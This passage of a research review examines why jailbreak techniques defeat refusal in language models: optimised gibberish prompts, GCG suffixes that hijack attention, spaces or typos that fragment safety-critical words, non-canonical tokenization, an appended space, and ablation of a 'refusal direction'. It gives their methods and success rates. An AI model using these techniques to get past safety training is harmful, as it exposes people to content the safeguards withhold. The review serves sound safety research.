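where *p*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the prompt without token *i*. One of the original prompts for the stories model is a sentence about a boy called Bob who shows his friends a picture. Its twin is a string of unconnected words that includes "Timothy", "Pete" and "mitten" and ends with an exclamation mark. Removing the exclamation mark changes the model's output by 14.04. The next most influential tokens are "Timothy", at 2.55, and "Pete", at 0.70. In the original sentence, the full stop scores 17.82 and "Bob" 1.07.

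Typically, one token has a very large effect, a few have some, and most have little. In the models without chat training, the most influential token is usually a punctuation mark, and nouns are the largest group at the other ranks. Ordinary prompts follow the same pattern. The influence of punctuation fits poorly with the idea that rare tokens drive the behaviour, because full stops and exclamation marks are among the most common tokens.

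Melamed and colleagues could count how often each token occurs in the training text for two of the models, the stories model and Pythia-1.4B. In both, the twins use more tokens that are rare in that text than the original prompts do, and they use their tokens more evenly. Normalised entropy measures this evenness. It is 1 when every token is equally frequent and falls when a few tokens dominate. In the stories model, it is 0.710 for the original prompts and 0.897 for the twins. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 0.799 for the original prompts and 0.934 for the twins. The other 16 models might show the same pattern, but the evidence on frequency comes from these two.

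### Different hidden states, similar answers

Melamed and colleagues (2025) also examined how the models process the twins. At each layer, they took the hidden state of the prompt's last token, picked the coordinates whose averages differed most between original prompts and twins, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on those coordinates alone. The probes distinguished originals from twins with high accuracy, even when they used only a few coordinates. This agrees with *Unnatural language processing* (2023), which concluded from two earlier models that machine-made prompts follow a distinct pathway through a network.

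However, the probes may not be detecting rarity. As baselines, Melamed and colleagues trained probes to separate ordinary prompts from other ordinary prompts and from randomly generated ones. They report that both kinds of probe did little better than chance. If the random prompts were strings of random tokens, they were at least as strange as the twins, so the successful probes can't have relied on strangeness. But this inference depends heavily on how the random prompts were made, and near-chance accuracy on random tokens would be surprising, because a random string should be easy to tell from a sentence. The probes also read only the last position, where some twins have an odd cluster of punctuation instead of a full stop, which could explain part of their accuracy.

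Changing tokens generally disrupts twins more than ordinary prompts, and Melamed and colleagues expected the same to be true of changes to the hidden states. One layer at a time, they zeroed the coordinates that best distinguish twins from ordinary prompts, then checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. This changed the predictions far more than zeroing random coordinates did. But in most layers it affected ordinary prompts about as much as twins, which contradicted their hypothesis. The first and last layers were exceptions in some models.

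They also converted the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. In the chat-trained models, the predictions for a twin and its original are similar in the early layers, diverge in the middle ones, and become similar again in the last few. In the models without chat training, the predictions differ more, starting in the early layers.

### Do under-trained tokens give a stronger signal?

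Melamed and colleagues suggest that the rare tokens in their twins may be under-trained and therefore give the search a stronger signal. This explanation is unlikely to hold for the two models in which they counted token frequencies. They built the stories model's vocabulary from the same stories they trained it on, so its words occur in training, though some of the 46,137 entries may occur only a few times. Pythia-1.4B, like GPT-NeoX 20B, was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo found that Pythia's embeddings do not shrink to near zero.

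In the formula for a swap, *v*<sub>old</sub> · *g* is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the ranking depends only on *v*<sub>new</sub> · *g*. For an embedding at 5 percent of normal length, this product is only 5 percent as large as for a normal one that points the same way. In the two-coordinate example, a candidate with an embedding close to zero gets about −0.5 whatever its direction, which puts it between the good candidate and the bad one. With tens of thousands of tokens, many normal embeddings will point in a favourable direction, so a very short one should usually rank near the middle. The exception would be a position where nearly every normal embedding points in an unfavourable direction, since a very short one would then rank near the top.

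*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) notes that normalisation before the first layer evens out the lengths of the embeddings, so the estimate probably understates what such a token can do. Running the model on the token could show a large effect where the estimate predicted a small one, but the search runs the model only on tokens that reach the shortlist.

Rescaling also produces a large gradient at the position of any short embedding already in the prompt, because a small change to a short vector alters its direction a lot. But this gradient only describes how to move away from the token, so it doesn't help the token enter the prompt.

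Long embeddings are a more promising source of a strong signal. If the values of *v*<sub>new</sub> · *g* for normal tokens follow a bell curve centred on zero, about one token in 30,000 will lie more than four standard deviations out on the favourable side. Among tokens whose embeddings are 10 percent longer, about one in 7,000 will pass that same threshold. Tokens with slightly longer embeddings would therefore be heavily over-represented among the best candidates.

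Whether rare tokens have longer embeddings seems to depend on the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have markedly shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports a more complicated pattern in OLMo-1B early in training. When the model has a separate input table, lengths cluster between about 0.8 and 1.0 and have barely changed from their starting values. When input and output share one table, length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then falls for the most common tokens. With a shared table, moderately rare tokens could have an advantage, but the rarest would not.

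A search can also produce gibberish without using the model's gradients. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network to propose prompts and rewarded it for the model's performance on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of reviews. The best prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish, and many worked on other models too. Deng and colleagues did not set out to measure token frequency, so their results are better evidence about odd sequences than about rare tokens. But the results do show that gradients can't be the general reason optimised prompts look strange.

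### What a search blind to frequency would find

The rival explanation is that almost every entry in a vocabulary is rare. Token frequencies typically follow Zipf's law, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes. Under this law, the second most common token is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With *N* tokens, the *K* most common ones make up this share of the text:

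$$\frac{H_K}{H_N},\qquad H_m=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000, *H*<sub>1,000</sub> is 7.49 and *H*<sub>50,000</sub> is 11.40, so the 1,000 most common tokens make up about 66 percent of the text but only 2 percent of the vocabulary. Twenty tokens of ordinary text would include about 13 of these common tokens, compared with an average of 0.4 in twenty tokens picked from the vocabulary with equal probability. A search that ignores frequency will therefore return mostly rare tokens, even if they work no better than common ones.

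The entropy figures fit this account reasonably well. Under the same assumptions, ordinary text has a normalised entropy of about 0.70, and picks that ignore frequency have a value of 1. An even mixture of the two has a value of about 0.88, close to the 0.897 of the stories twins. This is only a rough check, because real vocabularies depart from Zipf's law and other mixtures could give the same number. But it suggests that the search could produce the measured result without favouring rare tokens, and that it does not pick tokens purely at random. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) likewise reports that optimised gibberish has lower entropy than random token strings.

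This explanation requires that many good prompts exist. If only one prompt worked, its tokens would show what the task required. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) checked this on toy models that predict sequences of two symbols, where every prompt up to a given length can be listed. Many prompts were almost as good as the best one, and there were more of them when longer prompts were allowed. A language model is far more complicated, but if good prompts are similarly plentiful there, most of them will contain some rare tokens because most tokens are rare.

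A corpus-rare token can be far from under-trained. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed Zipf's law exactly, the token in the middle of the ranking would appear about once in every 285,000 tokens of text. That is rare compared with "the", but a training text of one trillion tokens would contain it about 3.5 million times, which is plenty to train its embedding. So a search could return mainly corpus-rare tokens and hardly any under-trained ones.

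The number of rare tokens in a vocabulary does not fully explain why searches find them. The smallest Llama 2 model has only 20 confirmed under-trained tokens among its 32,000, so a search that ignored frequency would include one about once in every 80 prompts of 20 tokens. Yet the same few glitch tokens appeared repeatedly in Geiping and colleagues' prompts against Llama 2, so some property of those tokens probably made the search favour them. A very short embedding would not have this effect through the first-order estimate alone.

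### Searches with fewer rare tokens

A direct test of whether rarity helps would run the same search, with the same effort, on the full vocabulary, on only the most common tokens, and on an equally small set of rare tokens. The third run is needed because any cut to the vocabulary leaves fewer prompts to choose from, which could by itself make the search less successful. If rarity helps, the search should do worse with the common tokens than with the rare ones.

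Melamed and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment in the first evil-twins paper. They tokenized a collection of English text with the Llama tokenizer and barred the search from using the roughly 15,000 of 32,000 tokens that did not appear. The resulting twins had fewer strange characters and matched the original prompts just as well. The restricted search did better than the unrestricted one in 56 percent of direct comparisons, which was not a significant difference. So the search could do without nearly half the vocabulary, including most of the tokens that would look odd in an English prompt.

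This is good evidence that exotic tokens aren't necessary, but it doesn't isolate common ones. The 1,000 most common tokens would still be only about 6 percent of the remaining 17,000. Some of the barred tokens were probably common in other languages, so their absence from English text doesn't mean they were under-trained.

Melamed and colleagues also tried penalising prompts that the model itself found improbable. This made the twins more fluent, but they matched the originals less well and lost to the unpenalised twins in about 70 percent of comparisons. The penalised twins still beat GPT-4's suggestions 81 percent of the time. Removing unusual tokens did not measurably worsen the match, but favouring natural sequences did. This suggests that the search benefits more from being free to combine tokens in unusual ways than from being free to use unusual tokens.

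A second experiment changes the prompts after the search has finished. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) made 208 gibberish prompts that cause Pythia-6.9B to produce a particular harmless continuation word for word. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the continuation. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar material made up 46.6 percent of the deleted tokens but only 24.1 percent of those that had to stay. Much of what makes the prompts look strange therefore has no effect on the continuation.

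They then replaced each remaining token in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. For 76.4 percent of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. Some tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes and seemed to act as filler. Others had only a few, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token could hardly ever be replaced. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile. But the pair joining the last token to the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in ordinary text, so the end of the prompt tends to lead naturally into the continuation.

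Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced one token at a time, so their result does not show that a prompt would still work if all its rare tokens were replaced at once. Some of the tokens they replaced must also have been common already. Melamed and colleagues (2023) had reached a different conclusion from a similar test. They replaced tokens with the placeholder for unknown text and found that this harmed twins more than ordinary prompts, which suggested that even the strange tokens mattered. But the placeholder is itself an unusual input, and a token that it cannot replace may still be replaceable by several hundred others. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried a wider range of substitutes, so their test is more informative about whether a particular rare token is needed.

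None of these searches had to overcome a refusal. A rare token that is only filler in a prompt about soil could still matter when a model is close to the boundary between refusing and answering. The repeated glitch tokens in the attacks on Llama 2 are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Testing it would require running the same restricted searches on requests that a model normally refuses, with the judge and the search effort held constant.

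## Ordinary words broken into unfamiliar pieces

A model that refuses a request in ordinary English can also answer it after someone changes a few characters, for example by putting a space inside a word, even though anyone can still read the request. These failures don't require exotic tokens, so they can show how an unusual sequence of ordinary tokens affects refusal.

Llama 3's tokenizer splits the word "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", according to *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025). If someone types "pen guin", the tokenizer cuts the text at the space before it applies any merges, so "enguin" can't form. The model probably receives "pen", a common word with its own meaning, followed by one or more pieces for "guin". Changing a letter, as in "pengu1n", has a similar result, because in byte-pair encoding one wrong character blocks every merge that would have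 used the right one. A person still reads "penguin", but the model gets a sequence that rarely or never stood for that word in its training. When a small change to the text makes the tokenizer split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, the effect is called fragmentation.

### The logit gap

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argue in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* that fragmentation explains many of these failures. (They are not the Li and colleagues who counted glitch tokens.) In their account, safety training teaches a model to refuse when certain words appear as their normal tokens. Fragmentation removes those tokens, but the model can still work out the meaning from its pretraining.

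To measure the effect, they use the logit gap, which compares two kinds of opening at the first token of the answer:

$$G=\max_{r\in R} z(r)-\max_{a\in A} z(a)$$

Here *z*(*t*) is the model's score for token *t*, *R* is a short list of typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and *A* is a short list of typical compliant openings, such as "Sure" and "Here". A positive gap *G* favours refusal. Each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the highest-scoring refusal opening is *e<sup>G</sup>* times as likely as the highest-scoring compliant one. A gap of 1 makes it 2.7 times as likely, and a gap of 10 about 22,000 times.

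The gap covers only a few opening tokens. "I" is on the refusal list, though it can also begin a helpful answer. A reply that starts "It seems there may be a typo" begins with a token that is on neither list, so the gap can be negative even when the model neither refuses nor complies.

Li and colleagues tested the measure on four models, using 100 unmodified requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. A randomly chosen refused request had a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The figure was 98 percent for Llama 3.1 8B but only 66 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, so the gap predicts refusal much better in some models than in others.

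### How often the signal flips

The main experiment used 50 HarmBench requests and five models from different families or generations, each with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. An automated search chose where to insert spaces in the requests, which were otherwise unchanged. Of the requests that began with a positive gap, the spaces turned the gap negative for 80 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 84 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, 86 percent in Qwen3 4B, 92 percent in Mistral 7B and 100 percent in Gemma 3 4B. Across all five models, this happened in 209 of 238 cases.

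For four of the models, a language model judged the 167 responses that followed a flipped signal and labelled 48 percent of them harmful (30 fully and 50 partly). The share ranged from 29 percent in Qwen3 to 65 percent in Mistral. In the other 87 cases, the model still refused, deflected, gave only general information or answered a different question. The judge saw only the first 300 characters of each response, so a harmful label describes how the answer began, and the full answer may have been incomplete or wrong.

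The search was designed to lower the gap, so its success shows that adding spaces can do this, but not that broken words are the reason. Random spaces were far less effective, flipping the gap 29 percent of the time on Qwen3 4B, against 86 percent for the search. Li and colleagues suggest that random spaces mostly fall on existing token boundaries, where they break nothing. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. English text averages about four characters per token, so only about one position in four is a boundary, and most random spaces should split a token. Many probably split words that have little to do with refusal.

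A much larger test supports this. The researchers replaced one letter at a time in the requests and measured the gap after each of about 520,000 replacements across four models. Every replacement changed the token sequence, but only 13 to 25 percent changed the gap by more than 1. The sensitive positions were mostly in words that a language model had labelled safety-critical without access to the gap measurements. The effect of an unfamiliar split therefore depends heavily on which word it falls in, and the split alone is not enough to disturb refusal.

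### Controls for the broken word

If splitting a particular word matters, adding odd tokens while leaving the word whole should have less effect. Li and colleagues tried eight kinds of Unicode alteration that put extra tokens beside the safety-critical words without splitting them. These moved the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for inserted spaces, which suggests that a rare token next to a word has less effect than a break inside it. But the test covered only Qwen3 4B, and both averages are small next to the gaps of 9 to 16 that chat models typically show on harmful requests. The averages also ignore direction, so a change that strengthened refusal counted as much as one that weakened it.

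Another control changed one word per attempt, either a safety-critical word or a neutral one, with up to 200 attempts on each of 200 requests. A request counted as broken if any attempt produced a response without refusal keywords.

| Model | Safety-critical word altered | Neutral word altered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 13.3% | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.0% | 25.0% | 22.0 |
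| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.4% | 12.1% | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.1% | 16.1% | 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83.1% | 65.5% | 17.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.3% | 58.1% | 16.2 |

The difference goes in the same direction in all six models and is too large to be chance. It is less consistent when a language model judges whether the answers are harmful. Safety-critical words then have the advantage in only four models, tie in Mistral, and do slightly worse in the largest Qwen model. One likely reason is that altering the key word sometimes hides the subject of the request. The model then gives a confused reply that is neither a refusal nor harmful, but a keyword filter counts it as a successful attack.

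In Gemma and Mistral, altering a neutral word, one unrelated to the harm, got past the keyword filter on more than half of the requests. Broken safety words can't explain those cases, although 200 attempts allow many opportunities for success by chance. On a single attempt, the neutral-word rate is 6.3 percent for Gemma and 11.4 percent for Mistral.

Li and colleagues also looked for where in the network the signal fails. They split the gap into contributions from each layer, which together account for 65 to 87 percent of it. Most layers push towards compliance, and a few in roughly the last 30 percent of the network push harder towards refusal. They then reran the fragmented prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced the hidden state at the position that produces the answer with the state from the intact prompt. In four of the five models, the layer where this closed most of the gap came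 before the layers that carry the refusal signal. In Mistral it was layer 9 of 32, while the refusal layers run from 22 to 31. With 20 prompts per model, these estimates have margins of 16 to 21 points, so the exact layers are uncertain. But the pattern suggests the late layers may work normally but receive a poor representation of the request.

### Does the evidence show a coverage gap?

Li and colleagues conclude that fragmented requests fall into a coverage gap. They base this on the training data, tests of comprehension and a comparison with models that have had no safety training.

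Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets for digits in place of letters, inserted spaces and erratic capitals, and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. The scanner is reliable for digits and capitals but weaker for spaces. In tests on artificial examples, it caught all prompts with ten inserted spaces, 53 percent of those with six and 30 percent of those with three. Li and colleagues say the effective attacks use at least ten, though one of their own examples flips the gap with eight. This weakness probably matters little. If the 30,000 examples were a random sample, finding none would put the true share of fragmented prompts below about 0.01 percent if the scanner caught all of them, and below about 0.03 percent if it caught only 30 percent.

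A more serious limit is that these public datasets were used as a substitute for the private data used to train the tested models. The scan also did not account for accidental typos, which must sometimes appear in prompts and which fragment words in the same way. Finally, the absence of fragmented prompts shows that there is a gap but does not establish that the gap causes the failures.

In the comprehension test, five models had to say what each of 20 fragmented safety-related words referred to. Qwen2.5 identified 60 percent of them, Llama 45, Mistral 40, Qwen3 35 and Gemma 30. The test had no baseline for guessing, but a model would be unlikely to name the right word by chance. Still, the models missed 40 to 70 percent of the words, at least without a surrounding sentence to help. The 80 harmful or partly harmful answers in the main experiment are better evidence of understanding, because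 a model can hardly give a harmful answer to a request it hasn't understood at all.

In their last comparison, Li and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar tokens suppress refusal because pretraining leaves them with weak associations, regardless of what safety training does. They measured the gap on intact harmful requests in three models before and after the training that turned them into chat models. The average gap rose from +1.6 to +13.6 for Qwen2.5, from +1.8 to +15.7 for Llama and from +2.6 to +9.0 for Mistral. In Qwen2.5, the refusal opening's lead grew from about five to one to about 800,000 to one. The researchers reject the pretraining explanation because the strong signal exists only after this later training.

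The comparison shows that the later training creates the refusal signal, but not why fragmentation stops it. Safety training could tie refusal to the hidden state that an intact word normally produces, and pieces the model learned only weakly in pretraining might fail to produce that state. The weakly learned pieces would then cause the failure even though the signal came entirely from safety training. The test also never gave the base models a fragmented prompt, so it doesn't show how fragmentation affects them.

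The base model also seems to be the wrong reference point. If fragmentation only removed what safety training had added, the gap should fall back to about +2, which still favours refusal, but it falls below zero. Chat training teaches models to begin ordinary answers with words like "Sure" and "Here", so a chat model should have a negative gap on any request it doesn't recognise as harmful. A comparison with the same chat model's gap on harmless requests would therefore better measure how much of that recognition has been lost.

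Training a model on fragmented harmful requests is a direct test of the coverage gap. When Li and colleagues did this, it was at best a partial fix.

### When the pieces add up to the word

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), a study unrelated to safety, shows that whether a split word still produces its usual hidden state depends on the pieces. Busigin and Pinter took 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B represents as single tokens, split them artificially without adding spaces, and fed the pieces to the model. Near the end of the network, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the state the intact word produces. A cosine similarity near 1 between the two states means the model has rebuilt the word.

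Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gives a similarity of 0.91, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gives only 0.48. Splitting after "fo" gives 0.94 for "folder" but 0.51 for "food". When the similarity is higher, the model's predictions also tend to be closer to those for the intact word. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, its top prediction for the next token matches the one for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth.

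These failures don't seem to be caused by rare tokens. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" works almost perfectly, while splitting it into "advance" and "d" fails, even though "advance" is a common word with nearly the same meaning. After the failed split, the model predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The letter is common in training, but usually in other contexts. So a piece can fail to evoke a word because the model has learned to expect something else after it.

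The model rebuilds a split word in its early layers. Each layer has one part, called attention, that carries information between positions, and another that works on each position separately. In the second layer of Llama 2, attention passes a weak signal from the word's first piece to its last, and the other part combines that signal with the last piece's own vector. To show this, Busigin and Pinter inserted the attention output from a successful split into a failed one that ended in the same piece. This closed 53 percent of the difference between the failed run and a proper reconstruction of the successful word. The same two steps appear in twelve models from eight families, although some need up to ten layers. If refusal in the late layers depends on these rebuilt words, a failure in the first few layers could disable it, which would fit the location of the damage in four of Li and colleagues'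 five models.

Reconstruction fails often enough to matter. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), an earlier study of the same process, found that 23 percent of words that the tokenizer normally splits could never be decoded from the hidden states of their last token. The model may still use these words through another mechanism, a caution Busigin and Pinter also give about their own measure.

Both explanations could be partly right. A fragmented word could evoke its meaning strongly enough for the model to give an answer but too weakly to trigger a refusal at the first token. The decision to refuse usually comes at the start, while later tokens can draw on the rest of the request and on what the model has already written. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3 4B reasoned in writing before it answered, it often spelled out the intended word and then refused. Harmful or partly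 harmful answers fell from 5.5 to 1.5 percent of 200 altered requests. Writing the word in normal tokens may be what restores the refusal. But extra reasoning can help in other ways too, and a similar instruction raised Mistral's refusal rate on altered requests from 36 to 62 percent, while Llama's went from 70 to 64 percent.

Combining the two methods could help distinguish between the explanations. Busigin and Pinter can predict from an early layer whether a model will rebuild a split word, so researchers could sort fragmented harmful requests by that prediction. If refusal failed mainly when the model did not rebuild the key word, weak or misleading pieces would be the main cause. If refusal failed just as often when the model did rebuild it, the coverage gap would be the better explanation.

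### The same text in different tokens

A non-canonical tokenization splits the same characters into different tokens, so unlike inserted spaces, it leaves the text unchanged. For example, Llama 3's vocabulary allows "penguin" to be split into "p" and "enguin" or into "peng" and "uin". A seven-letter word has 64 conceivable splits, though many of the pieces will not be in the vocabulary. A whole sentence has an astronomical number of splits, and ordinary training uses only one of them.

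Models cope surprisingly well with the others. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested chat models on 20 standard benchmarks, with the text randomly split into finer pieces than in the canonical tokenization. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 percent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 percent. With every character as a separate token, the figures were 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes this resilience to the same kind of internal reconstruction that Busigin and Pinter studied. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the resilience varies by language.

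Some unfamiliar splits even improve a model's performance. Llama 3.1 normally receives the digits of a long number in groups of three from the left, so a million becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Letter-by-letter input also made the model better at counting letters.

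Unfamiliar splits weaken refusal more than they weaken accuracy. Geh and colleagues confirmed on a small set of harmless questions that accuracy falls gradually as the split moves away from the canonical one. They then searched for splits that would get a model to answer harmful requests, without changing any characters. They scored how fully each response served the request, from 0 to 1. On one standard set of requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2 7B. Most responses were evidently still refusals or poor answers, and the models are small. But the wording was identical, so the increase must come from the tokens. An ordinary user could not do this by typing, because the tokenizer would split the text in the canonical way.

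Geh and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. They argue that pretraining is large enough for a model to understand text split in ways it has never seen, while safety training is too small for refusal to generalize as far. Zheng and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. Base models given letter-by-letter prompts produced misspelled nonsense, even though a base Llama model could repeat oddly split words correctly 90.8 percent of the time, almost as often as its chat version. The ability to reply fluently to such prompts appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which is also small compared with pretraining and uses canonically tokenized text. A modest amount of training can therefore affect behaviour on splits it never included, at least when the new behaviour is as general as replying in clean prose. Refusal may need a more precise reading of the input because it depends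 on what the request is about.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the models could not distinguish an oddly split word from a misspelled one. Given one of each, the base model identified the misspelling 48.2 percent of the time and the chat model 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This makes it more plausible that typing errors, inserted spaces and non-canonical tokenizations disrupt refusal in a similar way.

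These results suggest that the rarity of the sequence matters more than the rarity of its individual tokens. "Peng" and "uin" may be uncommon, but the method does not require poorly trained tokens, and splitting a text into single letters replaces rare tokens with some of the best-trained ones. As with the re-encoded glitch tokens, changing the encoding changes the outcome even though the characters stay the same, but here the normal encoding is the safer one.

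### A single space

A familiar character can have the same effect. In 2024, *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* reported that appending one space to the end of a model's input stopped many open models from refusing. The space came after the chat template, where the model begins its answer, so a normal user could not have added it.

Breaking ordinary words into unfamiliar pieces affected six of eight models with about 7 billion parameters. On 100 harmful requests, the share of responses without refusal keywords rose from 3 to 100 percent for Vicuna, from 21 to 58 percent for Mistral and from 8 to 62 percent for ChatGLM. Falcon, which refused little to begin with, rose from 73 to 84 percent. Llama 2 stayed at zero and Llama 3 rose only to 3 percent. The keyword scoring was crude, but the researchers read 80 of the responses and agreed with it on 74.

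The space is among the most common characters in English, but the token for a lone space is relatively rare because tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it. In 10,000 web documents, the researchers found this token most often before a number. When they added it to the prompt, most of the affected models began their answers with a number, while none of the models did so without it. They conclude that the space leads models to start a numbered list, and a model that has written "1." has already begun to answer.

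A lone space is nearly the opposite of an under-trained token, because the model has learned what tends to follow one. Those learned continuations compete with refusal when the model generates its first word. The space also makes the template differ from the one used in fine-tuning, which could itself be a gap in the training's coverage. But an unfamiliar ending cannot be the full explanation, because other additions, such as a colon, had little effect on most of the models.

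The case of Llama 2 suggests that familiarity does help a model resist the attack. Llama 2 normally begins every answer with a space, so it has learned to continue from one. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions with a space added before each sample. The attack then succeeded 23 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent after the same training without the spaces. The retrained model was still vulnerable to other punctuation marks.

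## What an adversarial sequence does to refusal inside the model

The model computes the first word of its answer from the hidden state at the last chat-template token, whether the request has a gibberish suffix or has its key word split into pieces. Researchers can read and change this state, which allows tests that are impossible from the outputs alone. The state should look unlike those from ordinary use if an adversarial sequence puts the model in a situation it has never encountered, but fairly ordinary if the sequence makes the model treat a harmful request as harmless.

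### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}h(y_j)$$

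Here *x<sub>i</sub>* are the harmful instructions, *y<sub>j</sub>* are the harmless ones, and *h* is the hidden state at a particular layer and template token. Each pair of layer and token gives a candidate refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, with an average of (4, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference *r* is then (3, 0). Adding *r* to a harmless request's state of (1, 3) gives (4, 3), which is on the harmful side. Removing the direction of *r* sets the first coordinate to zero, so a harmful request's state of (4, 5) becomes (0, 5).

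Both changes had the expected effect in real models. Gemma 7B, with the direction added, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer after it was removed, and produced unsafe text. Their general abilities hardly changed. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9 percent.

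These experiments show that the direction causally affects refusal, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. Removing it also leaves some resistance in place. After the removal, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of test requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 22.6 percent with it.

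Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on the model's lack of an ability. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (Das, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) attributes Gemma 2 2B's vulnerability to groups of features instead of a single direction. The original direction is still a useful measure of how close a model is to refusing, but it probably isn't the whole mechanism.

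### From the suffix to the template tokens

Arditi and colleagues used the refusal direction to examine one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one unaltered, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The hidden state at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the unaltered instructions and for those with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it pointed that way only about as weakly as it did for harmless instructions. The random suffix was also new to the model, so novelty alone can't explain the difference.

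The suffix acted through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every available position a weight and combines their information accordingly. A head's weights sum to 1, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for everything else. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally put their weight on the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was present, much of that weight moved to the suffix and the heads contributed far less to refusal.

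One suffix on one small model is limited evidence. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran a much larger study on Gemma 2 2B. They produced 1,200 suffixes with GCG, Zou and colleagues' search method, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent, although each had been optimised for a single harmful request.

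Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to find the path through which a suffix takes effect. In each of 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked one later part of the text from attending to the suffix, by setting that attention to zero in every layer, and checked whether the attack still worked. Blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens consistently stopped the attack, while blocking the path to the words of the answer did so only occasionally.

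The template tokens pass on more than the choice of a first word such as "Sure". When the researchers forced the answer to begin with an agreeable word, so the suffix no longer had to produce one, the knockout still stopped nearly every attack. When they supplied a whole agreeable opening phrase, it still stopped more than 60 percent of attacks for most suffixes.

Activation patching tests the same path in the opposite direction. The researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same instruction. They then reran each failed prompt, replacing the attention output at its template tokens with the output from the successful run. This made most of the failed attacks succeed, even though their prompts did not contain the successful suffix. Also patching the first few tokens of the answer increased success only slightly.

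The template tokens are probably the most familiar tokens in the prompt, because they appear in every conversation in the chat training data. However unusual the suffix is, it defeats refusal by changing the model's activations at these tokens.

### How much of the final state comes from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's influence with a dominance score. In any layer, the attention output at the last template token is a sum of vectors, one contribution from each position that the token can draw on. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the contribution from position *i* and *y* is the total, the score of a stretch of text *T* is

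$$D_T=\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in T}y_i\right)\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2},\qquad y=\sum_i y_i$$

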